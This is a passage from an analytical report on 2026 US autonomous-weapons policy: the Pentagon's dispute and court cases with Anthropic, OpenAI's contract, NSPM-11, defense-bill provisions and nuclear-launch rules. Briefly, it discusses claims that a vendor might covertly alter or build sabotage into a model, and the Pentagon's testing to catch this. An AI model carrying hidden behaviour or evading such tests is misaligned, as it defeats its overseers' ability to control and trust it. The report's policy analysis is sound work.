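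The formal designations, dated March 3, were narrower, covering Anthropic's products in Pentagon systems and in contractors' work for the Pentagon. On March 5 the Pentagon's chief information officer gave the department's components 180 days to remove the products.

The negotiations were still going on. On the morning of March 4, Michael sent Amodei new contract language and wrote, "I think we are very close here." Two days earlier, in his memorandum, he had called Anthropic a hostile party and an unacceptable threat to national security.

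### Two designations, two courts

Hegseth had used two statutes, and Anthropic had to challenge them in different courts. It filed both cases on March 9. The cases ended with opposite results, partly because the statutes define a supply chain risk differently.

| | 10 U.S.C. § 3252 | 41 U.S.C. § 4713 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Who may pose the risk | "an adversary" | "any person" |
| What that party may do | "sabotage, maliciously introduce unwanted function, or otherwise subvert" | "sabotage, maliciously introduce unwanted function, extract data, or otherwise manipulate" |
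| Court | Federal district court in San Francisco | Federal appeals court in Washington (the D.C. Circuit) |
| Ruling | Unlawful, August 27, 2026 | Upheld 2–1, September 25, 2026 |

In the first ruling, on March 26, Judge Lin temporarily blocked the measures before her. On April 8, the D.C. Circuit refused to suspend the other designation. The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* quotes the judges weighing a "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" against having courts manage how the Pentagon gets vital AI "during an active military conflict". Judge Lin's injunction stayed in force because the two orders dealt with different designations, although the Congressional Research Service wrote that the D.C. Circuit's order undid it.

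In August Judge Lin ruled for Anthropic on nearly everything. Michael had warned in his memorandum that the company could disable or alter Claude during a military operation. By then the government had conceded much of this. Anthropic cannot reach a model once the Pentagon has installed it, and the model does not change by itself. The government argued instead that Anthropic might secretly build its moral views into a future model. Companies do train models to refuse some requests, and in 2025 the commercial version of Claude had refused prompts from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention until Anthropic helped fix the problem. But the Pentagon tests each new model before using it, and the government did not explain in its evidence why such tests would miss sabotage.

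She concluded that the designation was really meant to make an example of a company that had criticized the government, and that this violated the First Amendment. She also held that Anthropic should have had a chance to respond first, and that a supplier openly insisting on its contract terms was not an "adversary". She did not rule on whether Claude was fit for autonomous weapons, and she accepted that the Pentagon may buy AI from whomever it likes.

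The appeals judges read the broader statute differently. According to the National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds the Anthropic Ban*, Judge Gregory Katsas held for the majority that Anthropic "manipulates" Claude when it trains the model not to perform certain tasks, whatever the company's motives. The majority also found that Hegseth had acted because of the contract dispute, not Anthropic's public statements, since the Pentagon had kept doing business with the company through years of its advocacy for AI safety. It held that a chance to respond afterwards was enough, given the need to act quickly.

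Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented, writing that the law does not treat "a contractor's honest and upfront enforcement of restrictions" as a supply chain risk, according to ABC News' *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk* (2026). The National Law Review pointed out that on the majority's reading, a software company that can cut off a customer for not paying could also count as a supply chain risk.

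The two courts disagreed outright about the Pentagon's motive, and each had some evidence. Anthropic's refusal to sign is a good enough reason to stop buying Claude, and the Pentagon had tolerated Amodei's views for years. But a contract dispute less easily explains Hegseth's attempt to stop military contractors from doing any business with Anthropic, or his remarks about the company's "arrogance". Judge Lin was reviewing that boycott, while the D.C. Circuit was reviewing a narrower exclusion.

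The surviving designation lets the Pentagon keep Claude out of its supply chain, which is what it most needed in practice. By September 11 it was close to moving all its classified AI work to other models (Vincent, 2026, *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*). On October 13 Anthropic asked the D.C. Circuit to rehear the case, arguing that the majority had turned a law "aimed at hostile foreign actors" into one that covers every government contractor (petition quoted in CNA, *Anthropic seeks rehearing of case over Pentagon's security risk branding*). The government opposed the request on November 18 (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*).

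Two days later Michael told CNBC that Anthropic was "definitely" still a supply chain risk. In the same remarks, quoted in Freedom Bunker's *“Definitely” A Supply Chain Risk* (2026), he complained that Anthropic's terms ruled out "battlefield management applications" and "weapons development". Those bans are much broader than the two in the court record. Anthropic's general usage policy does prohibit designing weapons, but the company had agreed to drop most such restrictions for the Pentagon, so Michael's description fits its standard terms better than what it offered the Pentagon.

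### What the directive permits and Anthropic refused

The directive and Anthropic's terms overlap more than the quarrel suggests. The table compares them for several possible uses of Claude.

| Use of Claude | Directive 3000.09 | The terms Anthropic offered |
| --- | --- | --- |
| In a lethal weapon that selects and attacks targets with no one supervising | Allowed after senior review at both stages (1.2.c), or with a waiver of the review | Refused |
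| In a supervised weapon that selects people as targets | Allowed after senior review at both stages (1.2.c), or with a waiver of the review | Unclear |
| In a supervised weapon that defends a ship against missiles | Allowed without senior review (1.2.d(2)) | Unclear, probably allowed |
| In a jammer that selects enemy radars by itself | Allowed without senior review (1.2.d(4)) | Unclear |
| In a weapon that attacks only targets an operator has selected | Allowed without senior review (1.2.d(1)) | Allowed |
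| In separate software that recommends targets to a staff | Outside the directive | Allowed |

The unclear entries result from Anthropic's wording. Amodei defined fully autonomous weapons as those that "take humans out of the loop entirely", while the directive's definition also includes supervised weapons. Because a supervising operator isn't entirely out of the loop, Anthropic's ban may not have covered supervised weapons, even those that choose people as targets. It is also unclear whether the ban covered the jammer, which isn't lethal. Amodei wrote of autonomous weapons in general, but the usage policy described in court concerned "lethal autonomous warfare".

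Only the first row shows a clear disagreement, and even there the directive might lead to the same answer for now. If Amodei was right about reliability, a weapon guided by Claude should have failed the directive's tests. But under the directive, Pentagon officials make that judgment, whereas Anthropic wanted to make it for its own product and keep the ban until it changed its mind.

They also differ on when human judgment is exercised. American officials read paragraph 1.2.a of the directive as allowing a commander to exercise it before launch. Amodei compared autonomous weapons with the soldiers they would replace, and wrote that without proper oversight the weapons could not be relied on to show the critical judgment that trained troops show every day. His comparison concerns judgment at the moment of attack, which the directive leaves open.

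Neither set of rules limited what Claude was reportedly doing in Iran, where a person approved each target. Even if the Pentagon had accepted both of the company's conditions, it could still have used Claude the same way on the day of the strike on Minab.

### The terms OpenAI accepted

OpenAI announced its own agreement with the Pentagon on the night Trump and Hegseth broke with Anthropic. Axios' *OpenAI reaches agreement with Pentagon to use AI models* (2026) quotes OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, as saying that the deal included "human responsibility for the use of force, including for autonomous weapon systems". He said the Pentagon agreed with this principle and already reflected it in law and policy. Like Kathleen Hicks's pledge in 2023, this is a promise of human responsibility but not of a human decision on each target.

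The next day OpenAI published part of the contract in *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026). The contract allows the Pentagon to use OpenAI's models "for all lawful purposes". It bars their use "to independently direct autonomous weapons", but only where "law, regulation, or Department policy requires human control". It also cites Directive 3000.09 by date (January 25, 2023) as requiring rigorous testing of AI in autonomous and semi-autonomous systems.

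Very little of this goes beyond existing policy. The testing rule is already in the directive. The clause on autonomous weapons, read literally, may not forbid any weapon that the directive allows, because the directive requires human *judgment*, not human control. The Pentagon probably signed with OpenAI rather than Anthropic because OpenAI's limits depend on law and policy, while Anthropic's would have applied regardless of either.

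OpenAI said that its terms would still apply if policy changed, because the contract refers to the laws and policies "as they exist today". Howard and Versweyveld (2026) disagreed in *Can a Contract Freeze the Law on Autonomous Weapons?*, arguing that "lawful" means lawful at the time of use and that the published text has no "freezing clause", which lawyers use to fix the law as of the date of signing. They relied partly on a 1911 Supreme Court case about a couple who had received free railroad passes for life. Congress later banned such passes, and the Court held that the railroad no longer had to honor them.

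The railroad case is a poor comparison because it concerned a new law that made keeping the promise illegal. A looser directive would still allow the Pentagon to test weapons as before, and a customer can promise to do more than the law requires. Howard and Versweyveld's argument about the wording is stronger. The sentence on testing describes what the directive requires and does not clearly commit the Pentagon to keep doing it if the directive changes. OpenAI's best counterargument is the date, since there is little reason to cite a particular edition unless that edition is meant to matter. The clause on autonomous weapons, however, has no date. As Charlie Bullock of the research group LawAI told Howard and Versweyveld, the Pentagon can "change its own policies whenever it wants".

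OpenAI's technical terms add safeguards that don't depend on the wording of a directive. Its models run only in the cloud, with safety software that the company operates and updates, and OpenAI staff with security clearances work alongside the military. OpenAI argued that fully autonomous weapons would need a model installed on the weapon itself, which its contract doesn't allow. But that restriction doesn't rule out a model in a data center that picks targets and sends them over a network to drones, at least while the link holds.

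OpenAI's arrangement also seems inconsistent with the case against Anthropic. Michael had called Anthropic a danger because it might interfere with its model during a war, although Anthropic had no access to the model once it was installed. OpenAI, by contrast, kept control of software that runs alongside its models while the military uses them.

In July 2026 OpenAI described its limits more firmly than the published clause does, listing "no use of OpenAI technology to direct autonomous weapons systems" among its contractual restrictions without the condition about law and policy. Broadband Breakfast's *Pentagon Hand Caroline Zier Now Leads OpenAI's Limits on Military Artificial Intelligence* (2026) quotes the company as saying its role is to help inform decisions, "not make them alone". Unless unpublished parts of the contract set a stricter limit, the Pentagon could reasonably answer that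 it agreed only to the conditional version.

The difference took on practical importance in June, when the White House ordered the Pentagon to update Directive 3000.09 within 90 days. If a new edition relaxed the testing rules, OpenAI could cite the date in its contract to argue that the old rules still applied, though a court might not agree. If the Pentagon no longer required a person to approve some kind of attack, the contract's clause on autonomous weapons would cover less, and OpenAI would have to rely on its own software and staff.

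## The 2026 order to rewrite the directive, and Congress's response

On June 5, 2026, President Trump signed NSPM-11, a memorandum on AI in the armed forces and intelligence agencies. It gave the Pentagon 90 days, until September 3, to issue an updated Directive 3000.09. As of December 6, the Pentagon had apparently not published a new edition. By then Congress was negotiating over a defense bill that could write parts of the existing policy into law.

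### What the memorandum orders

The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) does not specify which clauses of the directive to change. Paragraph 3(a) says the update should ensure the "deliberate adoption" of AI systems that respect the chain of command, and must be consistent with the general policy in section 2. That section tells agencies to speed up their use of AI by "eliminating unnecessary barriers to rapid deployment" and to make sure that AI is "reliable, robust, steerable, and controllable". Pentagon officials could cite the first instruction to weaken the senior review or the second to keep it.

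The memorandum defines controllability as the ability to "monitor the operation and outcomes of a system and take corrective action", which is a weaker standard than the word may suggest. Under the 2023 directive, the operator of a supervised weapon must be able to stop an engagement before it does unacceptable damage. The memorandum's definition doesn't require corrective action to come before the damage, so retraining a drone's software after the drone has hit the wrong truck could count.

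The accountability clause is narrower than its title suggests. Commanders and agency heads "remain responsible and accountable" for obligations concerning censorship, ideological bias, unlawful surveillance and civil liberties, but the clause does not mention the use of force. The memorandum never uses the phrase "human judgment", and it mentions "appropriate human oversight" only in a criticism of America's competitors for neglecting it. This does not repeal the directive's own rule on judgment, but the memorandum does not instruct the officials rewriting that rule to keep it.

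The Pentagon must also now review the directive every year. The first edition lasted a decade. In NOTUS's *The U.S. Military's AI Policy Is Up For Debate*, Senator Mike Rounds, a South Dakota Republican, argued for faster updates, saying that any policy on this technology is outdated six months later. But weapons take much longer than a year to develop, so a program could pass its first senior review under one edition and have its second under another with different tests.

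The deadlines are also in an awkward order, because the Pentagon had to revise its rules on testing autonomous weapons a month before the standard methods for testing AI were due. The memorandum gave military and intelligence officials 120 days, until October 3, to submit those methods. A classified annex on "sensitive national security issues" was due on the same day as the revised directive. The memorandum doesn't identify those issues, so it is unclear whether the annex deals with weapons.

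### New terms for suppliers

Trump signed the memorandum three months after the break with Anthropic, and its clauses on suppliers read like a response to that dispute. The clauses require agencies to ensure that no company can block, disable, degrade or "materially modify without Federal Government knowledge and approval" any AI the military depends on.

Anthropic's arrangement may already have met this condition, since the government conceded in court that the company cannot access a model after the Pentagon has installed it. OpenAI's arrangement is harder to reconcile with the condition, because its models run in the cloud with safety software that the company controls. If the words "without Federal Government knowledge and approval" apply only to modifying a system, as seems likely from the grammar, the rule bars a supplier from having the power to block the system's use even with the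 government's consent, and almost any company that hosts its own model has that power. But the memorandum lets agencies enforce the rule "through contractual clauses", so in practice a promise not to cut off service might be enough.

The White House also told agencies to end contracts, as far as the law allows, with companies that repeatedly act in ways inconsistent with section 2. This also applies to subcontractors. An agency can grant an exception for up to a year if national security requires it, but must report the exception to two White House advisers within 30 days.

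The memorandum's clauses deal with a supplier's technical power to enforce limits on how the military uses its product. They do not expressly forbid the supplier to negotiate such limits, but Hegseth had already forbidden that in January with his demand for "any lawful use". Together, the two documents leave the directive and the law as the main restrictions on how the Pentagon uses a commercial model, which makes the content of the directive's next edition more important.

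### No published update by December

On September 16, almost two weeks after the deadline, Military Times' *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn* (2026) still described the 2023 directive as the rule in force. Without a newer text, a clause-by-clause comparison is not possible.

The Pentagon may be late, or it may have finished the update without publishing it, as it did with the April targeting doctrine. The second explanation seems less likely, because both earlier editions of the directive were public and the Pentagon has to tell Congress about changes to it.

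In June a Pentagon official told NOTUS that the directive says "a human operator has always been in the loop" when the military uses autonomous capabilities. The directive contains no such statement, and its drafters deliberately left out the phrase "human in the loop." If the next edition required a human operator in the loop, it would be much stricter than the current one.

Horowitz, who oversaw the 2023 rewrite, told NOTUS that he was not especially worried about the new one because he trusts the military to insist on reliable weapons. Soldiers have good reason to reject a weapon that might fire on them, but the Army sent Patriot to Iraq despite tests showing that it misclassified aircraft. Horowitz also said that Congress could make a difference by passing a law that puts people at the center of decisions to use force.

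### What critics asked for

Ruben Gallego, an Arizona Democrat and Marine combat veteran, wrote to Hegseth a week after Trump signed the memorandum. Gallego (2026) asked six questions and wanted answers by June 26. The first was how the new directive would prevent friendly fire from autonomous weapons, semi-autonomous weapons or "targeting recommendations produced by AI-enabled decision support systems". The current directive probably does not cover those recommendations when they come from separate software such as Maven, so a full answer would have to go beyond the current directive's scope.

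Gallego's next two questions were about enemy sabotage. American forces depend on allies for bases and for permission to fly over their territory. If an American drone killed the host country's soldiers or civilians, its government might withdraw that permission. An enemy therefore has a reason to fool the drone into doing so, and Gallego asked whether the Pentagon had studied this. This problem is harder than the one in 2003, when the Tornado matched Patriot's criteria for an anti-radiation missile by accident. An enemy who learned the criteria a drone's software uses could deliberately make a friendly vehicle match them.

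Gallego also asked how the Pentagon would protect civilians in host countries and whether it had briefed allies about autonomous weapons on their territory. He asked whether anyone worked full time on civilian harm at the Defense Autonomous Warfare Group, which develops and buys drones for the Pentagon. DefenseScoop's *Senator questions Pentagon's plan to revise autonomous weapons policy* reports that Gallego sent copies to the group's director and to Emil Michael, one of the officials who vote in the senior review. The following week Gallego told NOTUS that he had not heard back.

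One of two proposals from outside government on the directive's definitions, published by Just Security in July, argues that the directive needs tighter definitions but no overhaul. People routinely confuse semi-autonomous weapons, operator-supervised weapons and lethal autonomous weapons, and the newer phrase "agentic warfare" has added to the confusion. The article also suggests that the existing categories may be too broad to account for different kinds of target groups. Clearer wording would help most with borderline cases, such as a loitering munition that a commander sends against one tank formation, but would not bring any new kind of system under the policy.

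CSIS wants kill-chain software to count as a weapon system in its own right. Other weapons must go through the senior review again after every substantial change, but engineers update this software every few weeks. Applying the same rule to it would either overwhelm the reviewers or push them to define "substantial" very loosely. CSIS is right that decisions are moving into these programs, but its definition would need a review process designed for software.

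### What Congress had already required

Before 2026 Congress had mostly asked to be told things. Three annual defense acts contain the main requirements:

- Section 251 of the 2024 act requires the Pentagon to notify the defense committees within 30 days of changing Directive 3000.09.
- Section 1066 of the 2025 act requires annual reports on the approval and deployment of lethal autonomous weapons.
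- Section 1061 of the 2026 act requires notice when the Pentagon waives the senior review.

Together, the three laws require the Pentagon to tell Congress most of what outsiders have failed to learn from it since 2023. Members of the relevant committees should be able to find out whether any weapon has passed the senior review and whether anyone has waived the review, but the committees don't have to make that information public. None of the laws stops the Pentagon from changing the directive, approving a weapon or waiving the review. Under section 251, Hegseth could abolish the senior review and tell Congress a month later.

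According to the Institute for Law & AI, the 2026 act also required a standard framework for assessing the AI models that the Pentagon uses, along with a steering committee of senior officials to set policy on advanced AI.

### The Senate committee's text

On June 10 the Senate Armed Services Committee went further with its draft of the 2027 National Defense Authorization Act, the yearly bill that sets defense policy, which would write human judgment over the use of force into law. *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (Liang, 2026) traces most of the wording to a bill that Democrats Jack Reed and Chris Coons had introduced two days earlier. The committee's Republican majority accepted that wording into the main text.

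The committee's draft also borrows from a bill by Senator Mark Kelly, the U.S. Senate's *Ultimate Human Responsibility in Defense Systems Act of 2026* (2026). The draft would require systems that let commanders and operators "exercise ultimate human responsibility over the use of force". Like Hicks's pledge in 2023, this requirement concerns who is responsible, not who selects each target. The committee also added more demanding requirements.

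| Subject | Directive 3000.09 (2023) | Senate committee's text |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Human judgment | Weapons must allow "appropriate levels" | Personnel must exercise "appropriate levels" |
| Stopping an engagement | Operators must be able to step in time only with supervised weapons | Systems must have a means of intervention or termination, and a fail-safe for manual control |
| Records | The relevant staff must be able to audit AI | Systems must keep the data and logic behind target selection |
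| Failures | Each service monitors its own weapons | A repository collects failures, unintended behavior and near misses |
| Senior review | The Pentagon can abolish it | Only Congress could abolish it |

The row on stopping an engagement could matter most. Neither Harpy nor the jammed missile in Horowitz's example has a supervisor after launch. If the Senate's rule covers every autonomous weapon, and "intervention or termination" means that a person can act during the flight, the Pentagon could not legally use such weapons. Most of them could comply, however, if a timer that destroys the weapon after an hour counts as termination. The requirement for manual control is harder to meet with a timer, because it needs a working link. The Pentagon would certainly argue for the loose reading, and the committee probably did not intend a ban, since according to Liang it also urged the department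 to "maximize uses" of these technologies.

Keeping records for investigators is another problem, because an attack drone usually destroys itself along with its target. Any data showing why it chose one vehicle over another would have to be transmitted beforehand. Even with that data, the "logic" may be hard to recover. Joseph Chapa, a former officer who studies military ethics, told a congressional hearing in September that it can be difficult to reconstruct how complex AI systems reached a recommendation. He also warned that small changes in such a system's input can produce very different results, as Military Times reported.

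An incident repository could warn units about problems like the false missile tracks that a Patriot unit in Jordan saw before the 2003 invasion. Near misses are especially useful because crews see many more of them than shootdowns. The repository would still depend on units reporting their own mistakes. The Pentagon has also lost some of its capacity to investigate civilian harm. In May its inspector general found that the department had lost or reassigned staff who worked on the issue, stopped paying for a data platform and let the senior steering committee lapse.

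The draft would make the Pentagon's independent testing office responsible for checking that weapons work in realistic conditions against an enemy who adapts. The Pentagon's 2027 budget request would cut that office's funding by two-thirds, so it would have to take on the new work as it shrank. The legal duty to test would achieve much less if the office could not afford the tests.

The Senate text also covers some AI that is not part of a weapon. NOTUS reports that the military could not use AI to plan attacks without appropriate levels of human judgment. Bloomberg Law's *Anthropic Fears Lead to Proposed Ban on AI Killer Robots, Spying* (2026) reports a similar restriction on applying lethal force, and a ban on using AI to monitor, track or profile people in the United States. These provisions overlap with the two limits Anthropic had insisted on, although the bill would still allow fully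 autonomous weapons. The bill would also require that people make the decision to launch nuclear weapons.

Congress would still not define "appropriate". The draft lists features that a system must have, but it sets no minimum for the time or information a person needs before approving an attack. At the September hearing, the Ukrainian researcher Anna Mysyshyn said, "The approval button alone does not demonstrate the control." An officer with nine seconds per target still has a supervisor's role, a way to stop the attack and a record of what the software recommended, and so might satisfy every item on the Senate's list.

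*Civilian Protection in the Age of Military AI* (Wilbanks and Chappell, 2026) also concludes that the Senate proposals leave important gaps in the protection of civilians. A smaller provision from Kelly and Tom Cotton, an Arkansas Republican, deserves more attention than it has had. It would have the Pentagon assess how AI affects "the maintenance and retention of essential warfighter skills". A person who has lost the skill to check a recommendation cannot exercise much judgment over it, and Patriot officers' skill at tracking aircraft had faded from disuse.

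### The House version, and where the bill stands

The House Armed Services Committee had approved its own version on June 5, the day Trump signed NSPM-11. It would direct the Pentagon to update its policy on autonomous weapons and military AI, taking account of many of the same issues as the Senate text. Because it is less specific and leaves more for the Pentagon to decide, it would only weakly constrain a department that is already rewriting the policy under White House orders.

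The House started from a better description of the problem in one respect. Language from its cyber and innovation subcommittee, quoted in Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Congress Wants Controls on How AI is Used for Targeting and Planning*, covers AI that influences decisions about force, including systems for "target development, weaponeering, or engagement recommendation". Weaponeering means matching a weapon to a target. The subcommittee's language describes Maven almost exactly, so applying it to Maven wouldn't require deciding whether Maven is a weapon.

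The war with Iran then delayed both bills. On July 14 the Senate voted 50–46 to take up its version (LegiScan, *National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027*, 2026), short of the 60 votes needed. The House passed its bill 216–212 eight days later (Lee, *House Passes $1.15 Trillion Defense Spending Bill*, 2026). Most Democrats voted no in protest at the war. The House also arranged to attach a disputed voter identification bill before sending the package to the Senate.

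Committee staff have been working on a compromise since September. The Legal 500's *The 2026 Midterms And The National Security Outlook* (2026), an analysis from mid-November, lists the main issues still open, including total spending, Iran, stock buybacks and the department's name, but not the rules on autonomous weapons. The two sides may have had no serious disagreement over those rules, or they may have considered them less important than a trillion-dollar disagreement over spending.

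On December 3 the Senate's Republican leader, John Thune, began the process for a vote on a large package that might combine the defense bill with government funding, which runs out on December 11. Richman (2026), in *Thune Kicks Off Process For Senate Vote On Megabill That Includes NDAA*, quotes him as saying that the text would have to come out that weekend. Republicans need some Democratic votes, and many Democrats want the package to cut off money for offensive operations against Iran. Coons, whose bill supplied much of the language on human judgment, told the Associated Press that this demand was "very broadly popular" among Senate Democrats (*Democrats see new leverage to restrict Trump's war in Iran*, WSOC-TV). The fate of his provisions therefore depends partly on negotiations over Iran funding.

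Any deal in Congress would still need Trump's signature, and Adam Smith, the senior Democrat on the House committee, has said he is not sure Trump would sign. If the bill fails, it expires when this Congress ends in early January. Democrats, who wrote most of the Senate's provisions on autonomous weapons, will then control both chambers and could try again. Until a law passes, the Pentagon can decide how much of the 2023 directive to keep.

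### The Autonomous Warfare Command

Meanwhile, the Pentagon is building an organization to field many more of these weapons. In April Hegseth told the House committee to expect a "sub-unified command" for autonomous warfare, which would have sat under an existing headquarters. On September 30 he announced a bigger organization, the U.S. Autonomous Warfare Command, led by a four-star officer. The project to set it up is named Agincourt, after the 1415 battle in which English longbowmen beat a larger French army.

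In a November 30 memorandum, the project's two leaders said they plan to send Trump a nominee for commander by January 7, 2027, and to have the command operating in a basic form by October 1 (Vincent, 2026, *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*). Hegseth wants the command to have "service-like authorities", which would let it train people and buy equipment somewhat as the Army or Navy does. The leaders describe its mission as working with industry to "rapidly build and sustain scalable, cost-effective unmanned capabilities".

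A new combatant command needs an act of Congress. Section 917 of the Senate's defense bill, as posted on Bill Sponsor's *Senate Bill 4784* (2026), would establish a Robotic and Autonomous Systems Command to write doctrine, train forces and supply them to the regional commands. In early December, Defense Daily's *Navy Nominations Clear Committee, Top Two Excluded From En Bloc Vote* carried a headline calling support for the command in the bill "tenuous". The project's leaders wrote that if Congress does not act, the defense secretary "can delegate available authorities as necessary".

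Funding is also uncertain. The administration asked for $53.6 billion to expand drone production, but it did so through a separate budget procedure that has stalled. The Senate's regular spending bill includes $6.2 billion for drones and defenses against them, about a ninth as much, according to MeriTalk's *Senate Panel Seeks to Shift Nearly $69B in Defense Funding*.

More drones do not automatically mean more senior reviews. The Pentagon reviews a type of weapon, so ten thousand copies of one drone need no more reviews than ten. A drone that a pilot steers to its target, or that attacks only what an operator has selected, needs none. Demand for reviews depends on how many designs can choose their own targets and how often engineers change them. If the Pentagon starts *n* such designs a year and each needs *u* substantial revisions a year, and every design and revision goes through both stages,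 the number of reviews is

2 × *n* × (1 + *u*)

Suppose there are 20 new designs in a year, each with two substantial revisions. Putting all 60 versions through both stages would take 120 reviews a year, or roughly one every two working days. The numbers are invented, but they illustrate how revisions would soon produce more work than new designs. In Ukraine, both sides have to keep changing their drones to get past new jamming, and a command whose stated mission includes adaptation should expect to do the same. The under secretary for policy and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs take part in both stages, so all 120 reviews would go to them.

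To handle that load, the Pentagon could approve families of weapons with set limits on targets and areas, and require another review before engineers change those limits. It could let lower-ranking officials approve minor revisions and give the testers more staff. It could also grant waivers, label more drones semi-autonomous, or drop the review from the next edition of the directive. Pressure to meet the October deadline could tempt the command's leaders to rely on waivers for "urgent military need." The Senate's text would at least stop the Pentagon from abolishing the review on its own.

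## Nuclear launch: the decision reserved for humans

Directive 3000.09 avoids the phrase "human in the loop", but the Pentagon uses it for nuclear weapons. The U.S. Department of Defense's *2022 Nuclear Posture Review*, a statement of the Biden administration's nuclear strategy, promises to "maintain a human 'in the loop' for all actions critical to informing and executing" the president's decisions to start or stop using them. The promise applies "in all cases", with no senior review to approve exceptions and no waiver for urgent need. This is the closest any American policy comes to a flat requirement that a person decide.

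The word "informing" extends the promise beyond the launch order to the people who tell the president that an attack is under way. But the promise covers only "critical" actions, which the review doesn't define, so officials could automate part of the warning system and say that part was not critical.

### What governments have promised

Like the directive, the review is a policy that a later administration can replace.

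Britain and France have made nearly the same promise. *Principles and responsible practices for Nuclear Weapon States* (2022), a working paper for a conference on the Non-Proliferation Treaty, commits France, the United Kingdom and the United States to keeping human control and involvement in all actions critical to informing and executing decisions on nuclear use. The three countries submitted it three months before the Pentagon published its review. In a joint statement on the UK government website, their ministers called the paper a set of principles and responsible practices, which is the language of a political pledge rather than a legal duty. In June 2022, Britain's defence ministry had also promised to keep its nuclear weapons under human political control, regardless of how it used AI in its strategic systems.

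China has joined the United States in a briefer statement. When Presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping met in Lima on November 16, 2024, they affirmed "the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons", according to the White House's *Readout of President Joe Biden's Meeting with President Xi Jinping* (2024). Biden's national security adviser, Jake Sullivan, said it was the first time the two countries had made this statement (the White House's *On-the-Record Press Gaggle by APNSA Jake Sullivan* (2024)). Dawn reported that China's official summary of the meeting made the same point. Two years earlier, the Pentagon's review had reported little progress with China on strategic dialogue and crisis management.

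The Lima statement covers less than the 2022 texts because it mentions only the decision to use nuclear weapons. A government could let software detect an attack, assess it and recommend a response, and still keep the promise as long as a leader gave the order. The two presidents didn't sign an agreement, and the statement doesn't define "human control".

A month later, Congress made it US policy in Section 1638 of the 2025 defense act that the use of AI "should not compromise the integrity of nuclear safeguards", as quoted in the Center for AI Policy's *FY 2025's NDAA Is a Valuable Yet Incomplete Accomplishment*. The section lists three safeguards: the functioning of the weapons, the checking of messages from commanders, and the principle of "requiring positive human actions in execution of decisions by the President". The last protects the steps after the president has decided, such as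 a missile crew turning its keys, and assumes that the president makes the decision.

The provision is a statement of policy rather than a ban. Its official title, given in AGORA's *FY2025 NDAA, Section 1638*, begins "Sense of Congress", a form lawmakers use to express an opinion. Its operative words are "should not", and a statement of policy normally gives nobody a way to enforce it, though officials would find it awkward to ignore. Encode, an advocacy group that helped develop the provision, therefore overstates its effect when it says in *U.S. Sets Historic AI Policy for Nuclear Weapons in FY2025 NDAA* that the provision ensures final authorization stays under human control.

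### The bans proposed in 2026

The Senate Armed Services Committee's draft of the 2027 defense bill would forbid the defense secretary to use autonomy or AI for "the decision to initiate the launch or detonation of a nuclear weapon" (Section 1647 in the text on Bill Sponsor). The idea goes back to a 2023 proposal by three Democrats and a Republican, according to Liang. The bill exempts mines, some defensive weapons and several other systems from its general rules on autonomy, but those exemptions don't apply to the nuclear ban.

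The Coons-Reed bill behind section 1647, the U.S. Senate's *Responsible Artificial Intelligence Defense Act of 2026* (2026), covered only the decision to launch. Section 1647 adds "detonation", which closes a gap. If a president ordered an uncrewed submarine to sea with a nuclear weapon aboard and left its software to decide whether to detonate the weapon, a person would have decided to send the weapon but not to detonate it.

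Including both "autonomy" and AI also matters, because a few sensors wired to a simple switch could launch missiles without anything most people would call AI.

The ban is not quite categorical, although Liang calls it that. It begins "Except as may be provided in another statute", so Congress could allow an exception in another law. It also restricts the defense secretary but not the president, who has sole authority to order a nuclear attack. The law might therefore stop a secretary from building a system to advise on whether to launch, while leaving a president free to ask a chatbot for that advice.

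The committee left out AI that chooses nuclear targets. Kirsten Gillibrand, a New York Democrat, had included it in the U.S. Senate's *Secure and Accountable Military AI Act of 2026* (2026), introduced on June 2. Her bill would forbid the Pentagon to use AI "for the selection of targets for the use of a nuclear weapon", or to execute a launch or detonation. The simplest explanation for the omission is that the committee worked from the Coons-Reed text, which had no such clause. It may also have wanted to keep planning software legal. Nuclear planners match thousands of possible targets to weapons years before any war, and a ban on AI in "selection" could cover tools that only sort data or check a plan for errors.

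Gillibrand's concern is sound, although "selection" would need a definition. There is a decent argument for leaving targeting out, because people have time to check it. According to the Pentagon's 2022 review, the defense secretary reviews and approves every nuclear plan, and lawyers take part in drafting. But analysts also had years to check the target entry for the school at Minab. A president choosing among prepared options in a few minutes cannot examine the targets inside them, so an error in the plan would probably still be there at launch.

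The texts cover different steps.

| Text | Warning and advice | Choosing targets | Deciding to launch | Carrying out the order | Legal force |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2022 Nuclear Posture Review | Human in the loop for critical actions | Not named | The president | Human in the loop for critical actions | Policy, which a president can replace |
| British, French and American paper | Human control of critical actions | Not named | Each government | Human control of critical actions | Political pledge |
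| Biden–Xi statement | Not covered | Not covered | Human control | Not covered | Political pledge |
| Section 1638 | Not named | Not named | Assumes the president decides | "Positive human actions" | Statement of policy in a statute |
| Senate committee's bill | Not covered | Not covered | No AI or autonomy | Not covered | Binding if enacted |
| Gillibrand's bill | Probably needs senior approval | No AI | Not named | No AI | Binding if enacted |

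The entry on warning in the last row comes from another part of Gillibrand's bill. That part defines "high-consequence" AI to include any use in nuclear command, control and communications that the defense secretary designates. A senior official would have to approve such a system in writing, after realistic testing and documentation of how it can fail. The bill lists nuclear target selection and launch among the uses that need this approval, even though it bans both elsewhere; the ban presumably prevails.

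The committee's version has the better chance of becoming law, but only if Congress passes the defense bill.

### What Stanislav Petrov knew

Shortly after midnight on September 26, 1983, Lieutenant Colonel Stanislav Petrov was on duty in a bunker south of Moscow that received data from the Soviet Union's early-warning satellites. The computer reported that the United States had launched a missile, then four more, and rated the warning as highly reliable. Tension was already high because a Soviet fighter had shot down a Korean airliner three weeks earlier. Petrov had no authority to launch anything. His job was to tell his superiors what the warning meant, and he told them it was a false alarm.

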